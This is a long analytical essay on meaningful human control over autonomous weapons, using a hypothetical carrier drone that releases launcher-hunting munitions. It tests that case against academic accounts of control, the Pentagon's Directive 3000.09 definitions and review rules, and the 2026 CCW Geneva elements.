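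"Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems: A Primer" looks at how people control weapons now and finds three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful. Third, designers have tested the weapon, and operators are trained to control its use effectively. No single person needs to have all the information. A pilot who bombs a planned target may rely on the people who chose it, and each person is responsible for their own part.

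The launcher mission could pass this test. The commander makes a conscious decision, and although the mission can't be recalled, Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can stop after launch as long as trained operators know how they will behave. But the commander may not have enough information. If reconnaissance shows that the marked area is an empty valley, the commander can judge that a strike on any launcher in it would be lawful. If the area contains villages, whether a strike would be lawful depends on where the launcher is parked, which the commander does not know.

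The weapons Horowitz and Scharre examined do not show whether knowing an area is enough. A person picks the target in most of their cases. The main exception is defensive systems that automatically shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. At least 30 countries have them, but people supervise them in real time and can switch them off. The opening mission has neither a chosen target nor a supervisor. CNAS (2015), the think tank that published their paper, also told delegates in Geneva that the components describe control over weapons that are not autonomous. It took no position on whether the concept was useful or necessary.

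People disagree about the purpose of meaningful human control. Some see it as a way to ensure that attacks comply with existing law. Others see it as a further requirement, so that a weapon could obey every existing rule and still be illegal without it. If a strike on a lone launcher in an empty valley complies with existing law, the first group has no complaint, but the second may still object that no human chose the target.

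Nesting mainly affects the testing component. Horowitz and Scharre use "weapon system" to mean the launching platform, sensors and communications links as well as the munition. Roff agrees that if an autonomous aircraft picks a threat, fires a missile at it and flies home, the autonomous weapon is the whole system and not the missile. Engineers therefore need to test the carrier and the munition together. For example, a carrier's camera navigation might usually be right to within 2 km, which is accurate enough to bring it home, while the small drones search a circle around their release point. Each machine could pass its own tests, but together they could search a town just outside the area the commander approved.

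### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, draw on Fischer and Ravizza's work on free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may recognise an excellent reason to go outside, such as helping an injured stranger, but fail the first condition because the phobia keeps them indoors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and turn the two conditions into requirements for the whole system of people and machines.

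The first requirement is *tracking*: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They define this with the help of Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose the relevant fact is whether children are near the target. A system that tracks this fact satisfies two conditionals:

- If children were present, the system would register that they were.
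- If children were not present, the system would not register any.

The system must then act on this information as the relevant people's reasons require, for example by holding fire. One good strike does not show that the system tracks those reasons, because it might also have struck if children had been there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A launcher detector could fail similarly if most of its training pictures showed launchers on bare earth.

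The launcher mission fails the tracking condition in most places. If a bus pulled up beside the launcher, the commander would have a strong reason to call off the strike, but the drone would dive anyway because its target profile contains nothing about buses. Whether a system meets the condition depends on which reasons are relevant and how wide a range of situations it must handle, and the theory leaves both partly open. Under the theory, people can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. An example from the theory is a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists but has its own lane. The military equivalent would be to use the drones only where no bus could come, such as a stretch of open sea.

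Tracking must hold "no matter how many system levels" separate a person from the final effect, and a released munition adds another level. Suppose the carrier's camera shows a line of refugees' cars and its software registers them. If the carrier can send the small drones only coordinates and a target profile, it cannot tell them about the cars. When a drone finds a launcher beside those cars, the carrier is already flying home. Each machine may respond correctly to everything its designers prepared it for, but the two together do not respond to the commander's reason for holding fire.

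The second requirement is *tracing*. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. In the same way, at least one person involved in designing or using a weapon must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

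The same person has to meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Between them, the two groups have all the necessary understanding, but nobody satisfies the tracing condition, which arguably leaves a responsibility gap.

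In the opening example, tracing might lead to the commander, if the commander is well trained on both machines. It could also lead to a launch crew who understand the carrier's engine, navigation and behaviour under jamming, but know little about the munition beyond how to attach it. This is a realistic worry where firms sell autonomy as separate modules. Even two people who each understand one machine may not know how the pair behaves when the carrier releases its load late or in the wrong place. Still, tracing is easier to repair than tracking, because an armed force could train one officer on the combined system and make that officer answerable for its use, but training people won't enable a drone to detect the bus.

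Wood thinks tracking is too strict a requirement. Suppose a smart thermostat adjusts an office to how warm its owner feels. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, even though a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes cold dangerous. The thermostat has not responded to an important moral reason, but Wood says that the owner still controls it and has simply neglected a duty. That seems right, but the owner could have remembered the visit and changed the setting that morning, whereas the commander had no way to know that a bus would stop beside the launcher. The objection is strongest where the person who sets the limits can foresee what will matter.

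### Control spread across the targeting process

These accounts concern whether someone has enough control over a weapon or an attack. Merel Ekelhof, who drew on interviews and conversations with over 50 practitioners, thinks this question often directs attention to the wrong person. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

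Her main example, from a blog post in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), is an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, a weather forecast and an estimate of civilian harm. Staff have already chosen the weapons and checked the target. The pilot flies within range, the computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses a switch. Satellite signals then guide the bombs. The pilot typically never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis.

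The pilot's action, considered alone, looks little better than pressing a button on a computer's instructions. Ekelhof argues that intelligence officers, lawyers and commanders made most of the important decisions earlier. She calls this distributed control, and would ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions.

By that standard, the launcher mission does not fail just because nobody acts at the last three decision points. Ekelhof sets no threshold for sufficient control, so the result depends on what people did earlier. In the F-16 mission they vetted a particular compound and estimated the harm from bombing it, which they cannot do for a launcher whose position they do not know. Armed forces normally handle such targets through "dynamic targeting", in which they find, fix, track, target, engage and assess a target that turns up during a mission.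 The "target" step includes considering the law and the risk to civilians. In the opening example, software finds the launcher and the drones strike it, but nobody considers the law or the civilians around that launcher, so no human controls the "target" step at any point in the mission.

Nesting also adds handovers. One team may plan the carrier's route while another chooses the munitions and a supplier updates the target profile. As more people share the work, each can more easily assume that somebody else has checked.

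### Whether controlled stages make a controlled strike

Defenders of autonomous weapons can use the idea of distributed control to argue that no human needs to be involved near the end. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, made an argument of this kind. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report it, commanders who follow NATO's procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and if they use it elsewhere, the blame clearly lies with them. Applied to a carrier and its munitions, the argument might go like this:

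1. Competent people approve the target profile, the mission and the launch.
2. The carrier and the munitions stay within the limits that these people set.
3. Between them, the approvals settle every question about the strike that a human ought to settle.
4. People control a strike if they have settled those questions, however early and from however far away.
5. Therefore, the strike is under meaningful human control.

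Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that commanders will be competent to give such approvals just because a procedure tells them to. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider, including the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. With nested autonomy, the general must go through the list for two machines and then consider how they work together.

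Even if everyone is competent and both machines work perfectly, the approvals may leave out the most important question, which is whether the strike would endanger civilians when and where it happens. Suppose a developer correctly certifies that the software recognises a certain launcher, and a lawyer confirms that such launchers are military objectives. An intelligence officer reports, from the previous day's pictures, that three of them are in the marked area, well away from any houses. The commander approves the mission on this basis, and the launch crew confirm that the approval is still valid. During the night, one launcher moves into the yard of a school where displaced families are sleeping, and a drone finds it there and attacks.

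Everyone did their job, and a human approved every stage that involved one, but nobody judged whether to strike this launcher in this yard. The developer judged a pattern, the lawyer a category, and the intelligence officer yesterday's positions. The commander judged an area, assuming those positions would roughly hold. Even if someone controlled each stage, it doesn't follow that anyone controlled the strike, just as a committee can approve every clause of a contract without anyone noticing that two of them conflict.

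A defender could say that the commander should have allowed for launchers moving into villages. That is a good reply, but it makes control depend on one judgement being broad enough to cover the actual strike, rather than on the number of approvals. Trabucco, who wants more attention to design and planning, says she is not suggesting that the stages "cumulatively constitute" meaningful human control.

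The best defence of the launcher mission is that commanders have never made a separate judgement about each shell. An artillery officer who orders a hundred rounds onto a crossroads does not know where each will land or who may walk into the area while the rounds are in the air. Roff makes a similar point about slings, longbows and nuclear weapons, which no one physically controls after release. On this view, if all these weapons are under human control, a drone that searches a marked area can be too.

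Artillery is a counterexample to the claim that a human must see each impact. But an officer who shells a crossroads has chosen the place, can ask what stands near it and will see the shells land within about a minute. In a launcher drone's mission, software chooses where to strike, and the mission may last for hours. A torpedo that searches for ships is a closer precedent, but most stretches of sea have fewer civilians than most stretches of countryside. Roff and Moyes also warn that if each new weapon broadens the meaning of "attack", commanders will formally comply with the law but have too little information to predict anything.

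Wood defends a more limited form of the advance approach. He argues that people can control a weapon that is beyond their reach if they restrict in advance where, when and against what it operates. Such a weapon is "will-extending" because it carries out what its user has decided. He contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, which replace the user's will. A ten-minute mission against launchers in a small, empty valley fits the "will-extending" description fairly well. In the school example, the drone carried out the commander's general order to destroy launchers, but the commander would have refused to order that strike.

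### Why a human in the loop may control nothing

Many people describe control in terms of a loop. In Wood's usage, a human "in the loop" has a direct part in the system's decisions, a human "on the loop" can override it, and nobody can guide or override an "off-the-loop" system after launch. The opening mission is off the loop once the jamming starts. These terms are useful for describing a radio link but of little use for judging whether a person understands what is happening. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that what matters is how far humans keep control of a process, not where they are in relation to a decision.

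Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon. The person is in the loop every time but has no idea what they are shooting at.

A modified launcher mission could have the same flaw. Suppose a faint satellite link survives the jamming but can carry only a few characters. A drone sends "launcher found", and an operator has ten seconds to press "confirm". The operator sees no picture and has had no briefing on the area. A human now acts at target selection, but the press fails all four accounts:

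- For Roff and Moyes, the operator lacks accurate information about the context, so the press is not a legal judgement about the attack.
- For Horowitz and Scharre, the decision is conscious but not informed.
- For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracking fails because the operator would press "confirm" whether or not there was a bus. Tracing cannot lead to this operator either, if they do not understand the drone.
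- For Ekelhof, the press could be one small part of a well-controlled process, as it was for the F-16 pilot. Here, though, nobody else has vetted this target, so the press has no earlier judgement to carry out.

Insisting that a person fire the weapon can do harm. Roff says it would be wrong to choose an unguided mortar over a more accurate system that would hurt fewer people simply because a person fires the mortar. She also warns against assuming that autonomous weapons are as accurate as existing guided ones. A drone can choose the wrong target even if it hits exactly what it aims at.

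The operator's approval would provide much more meaningful control if the operator had a clear picture of the launcher and its surroundings, training on how the drone makes mistakes, and enough time to refuse. Control also depends on what the drone does when the operator hasn't answered. If silence counts as consent, an operator who needs more time to decide has in effect approved the strike. Trabucco imagines a drone that requests permission to strike a vehicle before it reaches a residential area, then fires while the operator is still deliberating and kills six noncombatants.

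## How the Pentagon's directive classifies a carrier and its munitions

An American officer planning the launcher mission would first ask which category the weapon belongs to under Directive 3000.09, because the category determines who has to approve the weapon and how troops may use it. The directive is US policy, not international law, so it binds only American forces.

### Which version is in force

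Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the directive's first version in November 2012. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a full replacement in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, allowed 90 days for an update, until 3 September. As of early December the department does not appear to have published one, so the 2023 text probably still applies. The department may have published an update that attracted little notice, and the memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which the public would not see.

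It is hard to predict how an update would affect a carrier that has lost its radio link. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up AI adoption, but it also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor and correct a system. Nobody can do that to a munition without a working link. If officials applied the definition literally, the new directive would be stricter on the launcher mission than the 2023 one.

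Gallego (2026), a US senator, feared the opposite. A week after the memorandum, he wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over force. The pressure for speed has grown since then. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command is due to begin operating by October 2027, and that its mission includes building cheap uncrewed forces rapidly.

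### The definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 version relies on six terms:

- **Weapon system.** The directive adopts the definition in the department's dictionary of military terms. Published editions of that dictionary have included the weapons, the related equipment and people, and the means of delivery.
- **Autonomous weapon system.** After activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
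- **Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.** An autonomous weapon system whose design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before damage reaches an unacceptable level, including when the weapon fails.
- **Semi-autonomous weapon system.** After activation, it "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
- **Specific target group.** "A discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a particular model of tank.
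- **Target selection.** Identifying one target, or a specific group of them, "for engagement".

Under the directive, operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if a person selects its target, so adding a supervisor does not make it semi-autonomous.

An operator must also be a person. The 2023 version changes the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". A carrier drone therefore cannot be the operator of the munitions it releases.

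The change to the definition of "target selection" is more awkward. In the U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 version, selection meant determining that a target "is to be engaged", which sounds like a decision. It now means identifying a target for engagement, while a semi-autonomous weapon may use software for "identifying potential targets". The two passages are consistent only if identifying a launcher "for engagement" means choosing to strike it, not just noticing it.

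### No human in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" when approving the mission, hours before a strike. The directive also sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

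Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) suggests that, on a natural reading, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons. That goes further than the directive, which requires approval for such weapons but does not show whether anyone has approved one. Just Security adds that the department has never directly said it is not deploying them.

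### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must agree before the weapon enters service.

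The reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a legal review and evidence from realistic tests, including tests against an enemy that tries to interfere. Before the weapon is fielded, engineers must show that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

Early research does not require the directive's review. Engineers can build and test a prototype before formal development begins. For a major programme, that is at "Milestone B", a set point in the Pentagon's purchasing process, and for others it is after a preliminary design review. But fielding covers any operational use, even of a prototype. If American troops sent experimental quadcopters to hunt real soldiers, as Aero Center says it did in Ukraine, they would presumably need the directive's review even if they called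 it a trial.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from it:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects, not people;
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again selecting only objects;
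4. autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, could apply to a carrier. A carrier system that released a small interceptor at an approaching missile, under an operator's supervision, would need no senior review. The exemption would not cover the launcher mission, even if a planner argued that destroying an air-defence launcher also protects the carrier, because the jamming prevents an operator from supervising the attack.

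The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 version, the senior reviewers could ask for a waiver, but it could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version lets any one of them ask and omits the exception for legal review. Lawyers must still review the weapon because a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, requires it.

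### Limits of time and area, and lost links

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". The 2012 version mentioned only time. If a weapon can't meet both limits, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Two drones beyond radio range can't get that input, so they would have to stop.

These limits are loose because the directive sets no maximum time or area. A six-hour search of 400 square kilometres could comply if the commander intended it and testing gave "sufficient confidence" that the drones would keep to it. The 2012 version said tests and training should "ensure" this. The directive also doesn't specify how a flying warhead should stop. Diving into an empty field may be harmless, but the drone needs some way to detect that the field is empty.

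The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if their communications were jammed or otherwise lost, they would not select and attack anything that an authorised person had not already chosen. The same paragraph mentioned "sub-munitions", so the directive evidently anticipated weapons that release other weapons. The 2023 version has no such rule.

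The 2023 directive dropped the rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons from choosing their own targets after losing their communications link, but the change probably has little effect. Under the old rule, senior officials could still approve a weapon that did this. Under the 2023 version, a munition designed to do it has an autonomous mode, and the directive expressly sends weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes to senior review, even if crews expect to pick the targets themselves on most days. The change mainly makes the directive less clear, since designers now have to infer from the definitions what the old text stated outright.

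### Four versions of the launcher mission

Suppose the carrier, the munitions and the jamming stay the same, and only the operator's choice changes.

**(a) The operator picks one vehicle.** The operator marks a launcher parked at a farm gate, and a munition flies there and homes in on it. The directive classifies this as a semi-autonomous weapon, even if software tracks the launcher, recognises it and steers the dive, and even if the link is lost after the operator has chosen the target.

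The directive classifies munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if troops use procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area it can see when it switches on. During a two-hour flight, however, the selected launcher may leave and another of the same model may take its place. The munition would then hit a vehicle that nobody selected, but it would still be semi-autonomous if the procedures were sound. If its designers let it search for a substitute whenever the basket is empty, they have given it an autonomous mode.

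**(b) The operator picks a specific group.** A reconnaissance drone films three launchers along a hedge, and the operator selects all three. This is also semi-autonomous. The directive allows software to choose which of the selected launchers to attack first and when to fire.

Just Security describes a scenario in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. A carrier that flies for hours gives a formation far longer to scatter.

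The existing definitions suggest that the answer depends on what the munitions can tell apart. If another drone has followed the three launchers all along and passes on their positions, the munitions can still attack only that group. If they recognise only the launcher model, they may attack a fourth launcher that was never by the hedge, and the operator's selection no longer limits them.

**(c) The operator sets an area and a class of target.** This is the original mission, and the category changes to autonomous because the operator has chosen only a place and a description. Under the glossary, even a particular model does not count as a specific target group. A smaller area would not by itself change the category. But if the operator knew that the area contained exactly those three launchers and nothing else of that type, (c) would be nearly the same as (b).

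If the link worked and someone could call off the dive, the weapon would be operator-supervised. It would still need the senior review because it is used to attack rather than defend.

**(d) The carrier controls when to release the munition, which then selects the target.** This is also autonomous, for the same reason as (c). The directive has no separate category for software that releases a weapon, or for one autonomous machine that launches another.

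### When the carrier's own autonomy matters

Version (d) changes two things at once, so it helps to vary them separately. The table assumes that no operator can intervene after release.

| What triggers the release | Who or what selects the target | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Operator | Semi-autonomous |
| Carrier's software | Operator, before take-off | Semi-autonomous |
| Operator | Munition's software | Autonomous |
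| Carrier's software | Munition's software | Autonomous |
| Carrier's software | Carrier's software, which passes the target to the munition | Autonomous, if one classifies the pair together |

In the first four rows, the carrier's autonomy does not affect the category. A carrier can navigate by itself and release its munition at a programmed place without making the weapon autonomous, provided that a person has chosen the target. An operator's order to release the munition does not make the weapon semi-autonomous, because the operator can give it without knowing which vehicle the munition will choose.

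In the last row, the carrier's camera finds a launcher, its software decides to attack, and it sends the munition a picture of the vehicle. The munition then homes in on the one target it was given, just as it did in (a). But no person selected that target, because the carrier chose it and a carrier is not an operator. Someone who examined only the munition might still call it semi-autonomous.

### One review or two

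The directive contains no rule on whether officials should review a carrier and its munitions together. The 2012 text referred to munitions and sub-munitions that were semi-autonomous weapon systems or "subcomponents" of one, which allowed officials to review them together or separately. Under the 2023 text, the answer depends on the dictionary's definition of a weapon system. If that definition includes the means of delivery, the carrier and the munition it delivers are part of the same weapon system.

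The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. A carrier with two warheads under its wings is hard to describe as unarmed, but if one service bought the empty aircraft as a transport drone and another bought the munitions, both could go through ordinary purchasing without a senior review. Officials have to record why a weapon is exempt, but both records could be correct without describing what the machines do together.

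The rules on modifications reduce this danger. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures change so much that the approval no longer covers it. For example, officials might approve a loitering munition for launch from a trench, with a crew nearby and a few kilometres to fly. Releasing it 300 km away, after hours of jamming, would be a different mission in a different environment and would very likely require another review. A semi-autonomous weapon also needs a new review if connecting it to a new carrier makes it autonomous.

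It is therefore better to read the directive as calling for the carrier and its munition to be reviewed together, and only this reading gives a sensible result for the last row of the table. The testing rules support it because they call for realistic trials and "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", much of which would arise when the carrier hands over to the munition. A programme office that isn't sure what to submit can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 version created to advise on whether a weapon needs senior review.

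### Arguments over the definitions

The definitions have held up fairly well. They depend on whether a person selected the target rather than on the type of machine, so they still distinguish the four versions above, even though they were written before cheap FPV drones became common. In the department's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the core of the directive had not changed. Breaking Defense reached a similar view of the revision, which lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

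One weakness of the directive is that it defines autonomous weapons by what they "can" do, but semi-autonomous ones by what somebody intends. Just Security gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. For such a weapon, a software setting might determine whether it is exempt or needs three senior officials to sign off.

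The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in ways that would need senior approval without getting it. This rule is a real safeguard in peacetime, but it will be hardest to uphold when jamming makes the approved mode useless and the crew knows that the unapproved one would work.

Just Security mainly proposes keeping the definitions but stating how tightly bounded a specific target group must be. Its concern is that the directive's examples only imply that "any armored vehicle" is too broad, but the glossary already explicitly excludes general classes. The scattered tanks are a better argument for the change. The department could require a munition to abort unless it can match what it detects to the vehicles the operator chose. This would make (b) much safer, but commanders would probably resist it because munitions that met the rule would often return without striking anything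 or be wasted on a field.

The CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes a bigger change. It argues that officials still apply the definition to the drone or munition, when the software commanding it may be choosing the target. The paper would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether inside a munition or directing one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition would cover a carrier that chooses a target and hands it to a simple homing munition.

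Their proposal would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might include programs that only sort reports or suggest routes. Reviewing all of these could leave the three senior officials little time for the weapons that most need their attention. For carriers, a narrower amendment would be enough, with one sentence requiring officials to classify connected machines by what they do together.

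Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not specify what its central standard, an "appropriate level" of human judgment, is or who decides. It also criticises the change from "shall", which signals an obligation, to "will". A Pentagon official told a briefing for civil society groups that the new word was a matter of house style and not an intentional change. This explanation is believable because the 2012 version already used "will" for its testing requirements, and the 2023 version still uses "must" for the senior approvals.

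The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. According to Just Security, the United States explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment varies with the setting. A missile-defence gun on a ship and a drone searching farmland plainly call for different amounts. Senior reviewers decide what is appropriate for most autonomous weapons, but they need not publish their reasons, so outsiders cannot learn what level they thought appropriate for a munition that flies for hours beyond recall. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, observe that the June memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

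Congress may supply some of the missing content. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposed law that would spell out the standard by requiring weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The effect on versions (c) and (d) would depend on how officials read "allow". A carrier that permits supervision whenever it has a link might pass, even if everyone expects it to lose the link before it releases the first munition. If the law required supervision during the attack itself, neither version could fly into heavy jamming.

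## What states have agreed in Geneva

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report in Geneva on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is the closest thing to an international counterpart of the Pentagon's directive. Its core is a set of "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems, meaning draft provisions that could later go into a treaty, a political declaration or something else. States agreed on the elements without deciding what form the instrument would take, so the report creates no new legal obligations.

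The Group decides by consensus, so a single objecting state could have blocked the report. Its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had been revising a draft known as the rolling text since 2024 and kept cutting and rewording it into the final week. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, sets out the measures on human control in full. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of machine-made transcripts, records how delegations argued over those measures in the final week. The adopted wording of a measure may therefore differ from the draft's. Paragraph numbers also changed. The paragraph on legal reviews was number 39 early in the week, then 38, and 37 on the day of adoption.

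### One weapon system or several

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons that the elements cover. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the adopted version, which covers any combination of one or more weapons with technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

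The December draft required a "functionally integrated combination". In den Bosch told delegates that the replacement phrase, "operating together", means the same thing and avoids terms that delegates had understood differently. EJIL: Talk! disputes that the two phrases are equivalent. "Functionally integrated" suggested that a component counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A missile battery needs its launcher, for example, but can fire without data from a military weather station. Components can "operate together" with a much looser connection.

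Under the December wording, the test for the opening mission would be whether the two small drones need the carrier. On that flight they do, because they could not travel 300 km without it, and a carrier is a kind of launcher. But if troops could also launch the same drones from a trench, a manufacturer might argue that the carrier is a separate machine that only transports them.

That argument is weaker under the adopted wording, because the carrier and the drones plainly operate together until release. It is less clear whether they still operate together afterwards, when the carrier is flying home and the drones are searching. They probably should count as doing so, since where the carrier releases the drones largely determines what they can find.

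Paragraph 25 applies to the opening mission whether the carrier and its drones count as one system or several. Each released drone fits the description because it can find and strike a launcher by itself. The whole package also fits, since a combination may contain more than one weapon. The count matters when the carrier's software chooses a launcher and passes it to a munition that only homes in on the target it is given. The Geneva text is clearer on this case than the Pentagon's directive, because the phrase "operating together" covers the carrier and munition as a pair.

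An operator's order to release the munition would rarely be enough to show that the pair did not act "without intervention", because a drone that can choose its own target can still do so whoever orders its release. The December draft addressed such orders by specifying no human intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging, but the adopted sentence lacks those words. The order has some force as a counterargument only for the pair just described, if the carrier can choose a target but cannot release anything without an order. Even then, an operator who does not know what the carrier chose has intervened in very little.

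The broad wording can make it unclear what needs legal review. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the part that finds the target may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon system. Equipment that is not a weapon might then need a review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts. For a carrier drone, it makes sense to review the aircraft, its munitions and the software that connects them, but not every satellite that photographed the area the day before.

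### Capability and "specific" groups of targets

A few hours before the Group adopted the report, In den Bosch read out the understandings on which he said it had proceeded. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the description depends on what a system can do, including how it can engage a target, and not on what its designers built it for or its main function. Delegations had proposed wording of that kind, but the Group had not adopted it.

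A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid paragraph 25 by describing a munition as a weapon against equipment. Air-defence radars often have crews, and a warhead that can wreck the radar can also kill the crew. The manufacturer's intention that the search mode be used only in emergencies would also be irrelevant.

His other understanding concerned weapons whose targets people have chosen in advance. Under paragraph 25, setting potential targets or their characteristics does not take a weapon outside the description, but choosing a "specific group of targets" evidently can. In den Bosch explained that a group is specific only if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have determined it themselves, for instance by identifying a particular formation. If they set a category and the weapon selects which members to attack, it is still within the description.

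Suppose planners program a released munition to find any air-defence radar in a marked area. The munition can detect a radar's transmissions and follow them to the source. "Any air-defence radar" is a category, and the munition determines which radar to hit, so it falls under paragraph 25. It would still fall under that paragraph if the planners named one model of radar, because that only narrows the category. The same is true if the area happened to contain just two such radars, unless someone had identified those two.

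If a reconnaissance crew has found three radars around an airfield and the planners choose those three, the group is specific. In den Bosch's explanation leaves open what follows if the munition cannot tell those three from others of the same kind, as does the American directive.

The two understandings are also in some tension. A munition might be able to hunt for any radar, but planners might assign it one particular radar. Its capability puts it inside paragraph 25, while the planners' choice suggests that it is outside. In den Bosch said that delegations should read the sentences together and consistently, but did not say how. They are consistent if the exception covers only weapons that cannot go beyond the targets people gave them. Paragraph 25 would then cover many weapons whose crews normally leave the search mode off. That seems the right result for carrier drones, since crews will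 be most tempted to turn on the search mode when the link fails.

No delegation objected to these understandings when In den Bosch invited comments. But they are the Chair's statement, and a future negotiator could argue that the text of paragraph 25 permits something else.

### The measures on control

The December draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It listed five measures through which states should ensure this:

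- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as they concern the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets;
- effects that the people responsible can anticipate and control, including through limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements;
- mission parameters that the system cannot significantly change without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
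- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

The launcher mission meets more of the draft's requirements than might be expected, since the commander has set all four of the limits in the second measure. Nobody can deactivate the drones after the link fails, but the draft's "and/or" wording allows a self-destruct timer instead. Anticipating the effects is harder. The commander can do this for an empty valley but probably not for an area with several villages. A separate paragraph of the draft prohibited using a weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

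The measure on mission parameters would restrict some carriers. A carrier that flies on to the next valley because its software finds the marked area empty has changed the mission without a human. When two released drones coordinate so that one takes the northern launcher, they are only dividing up a task that the commander already approved.

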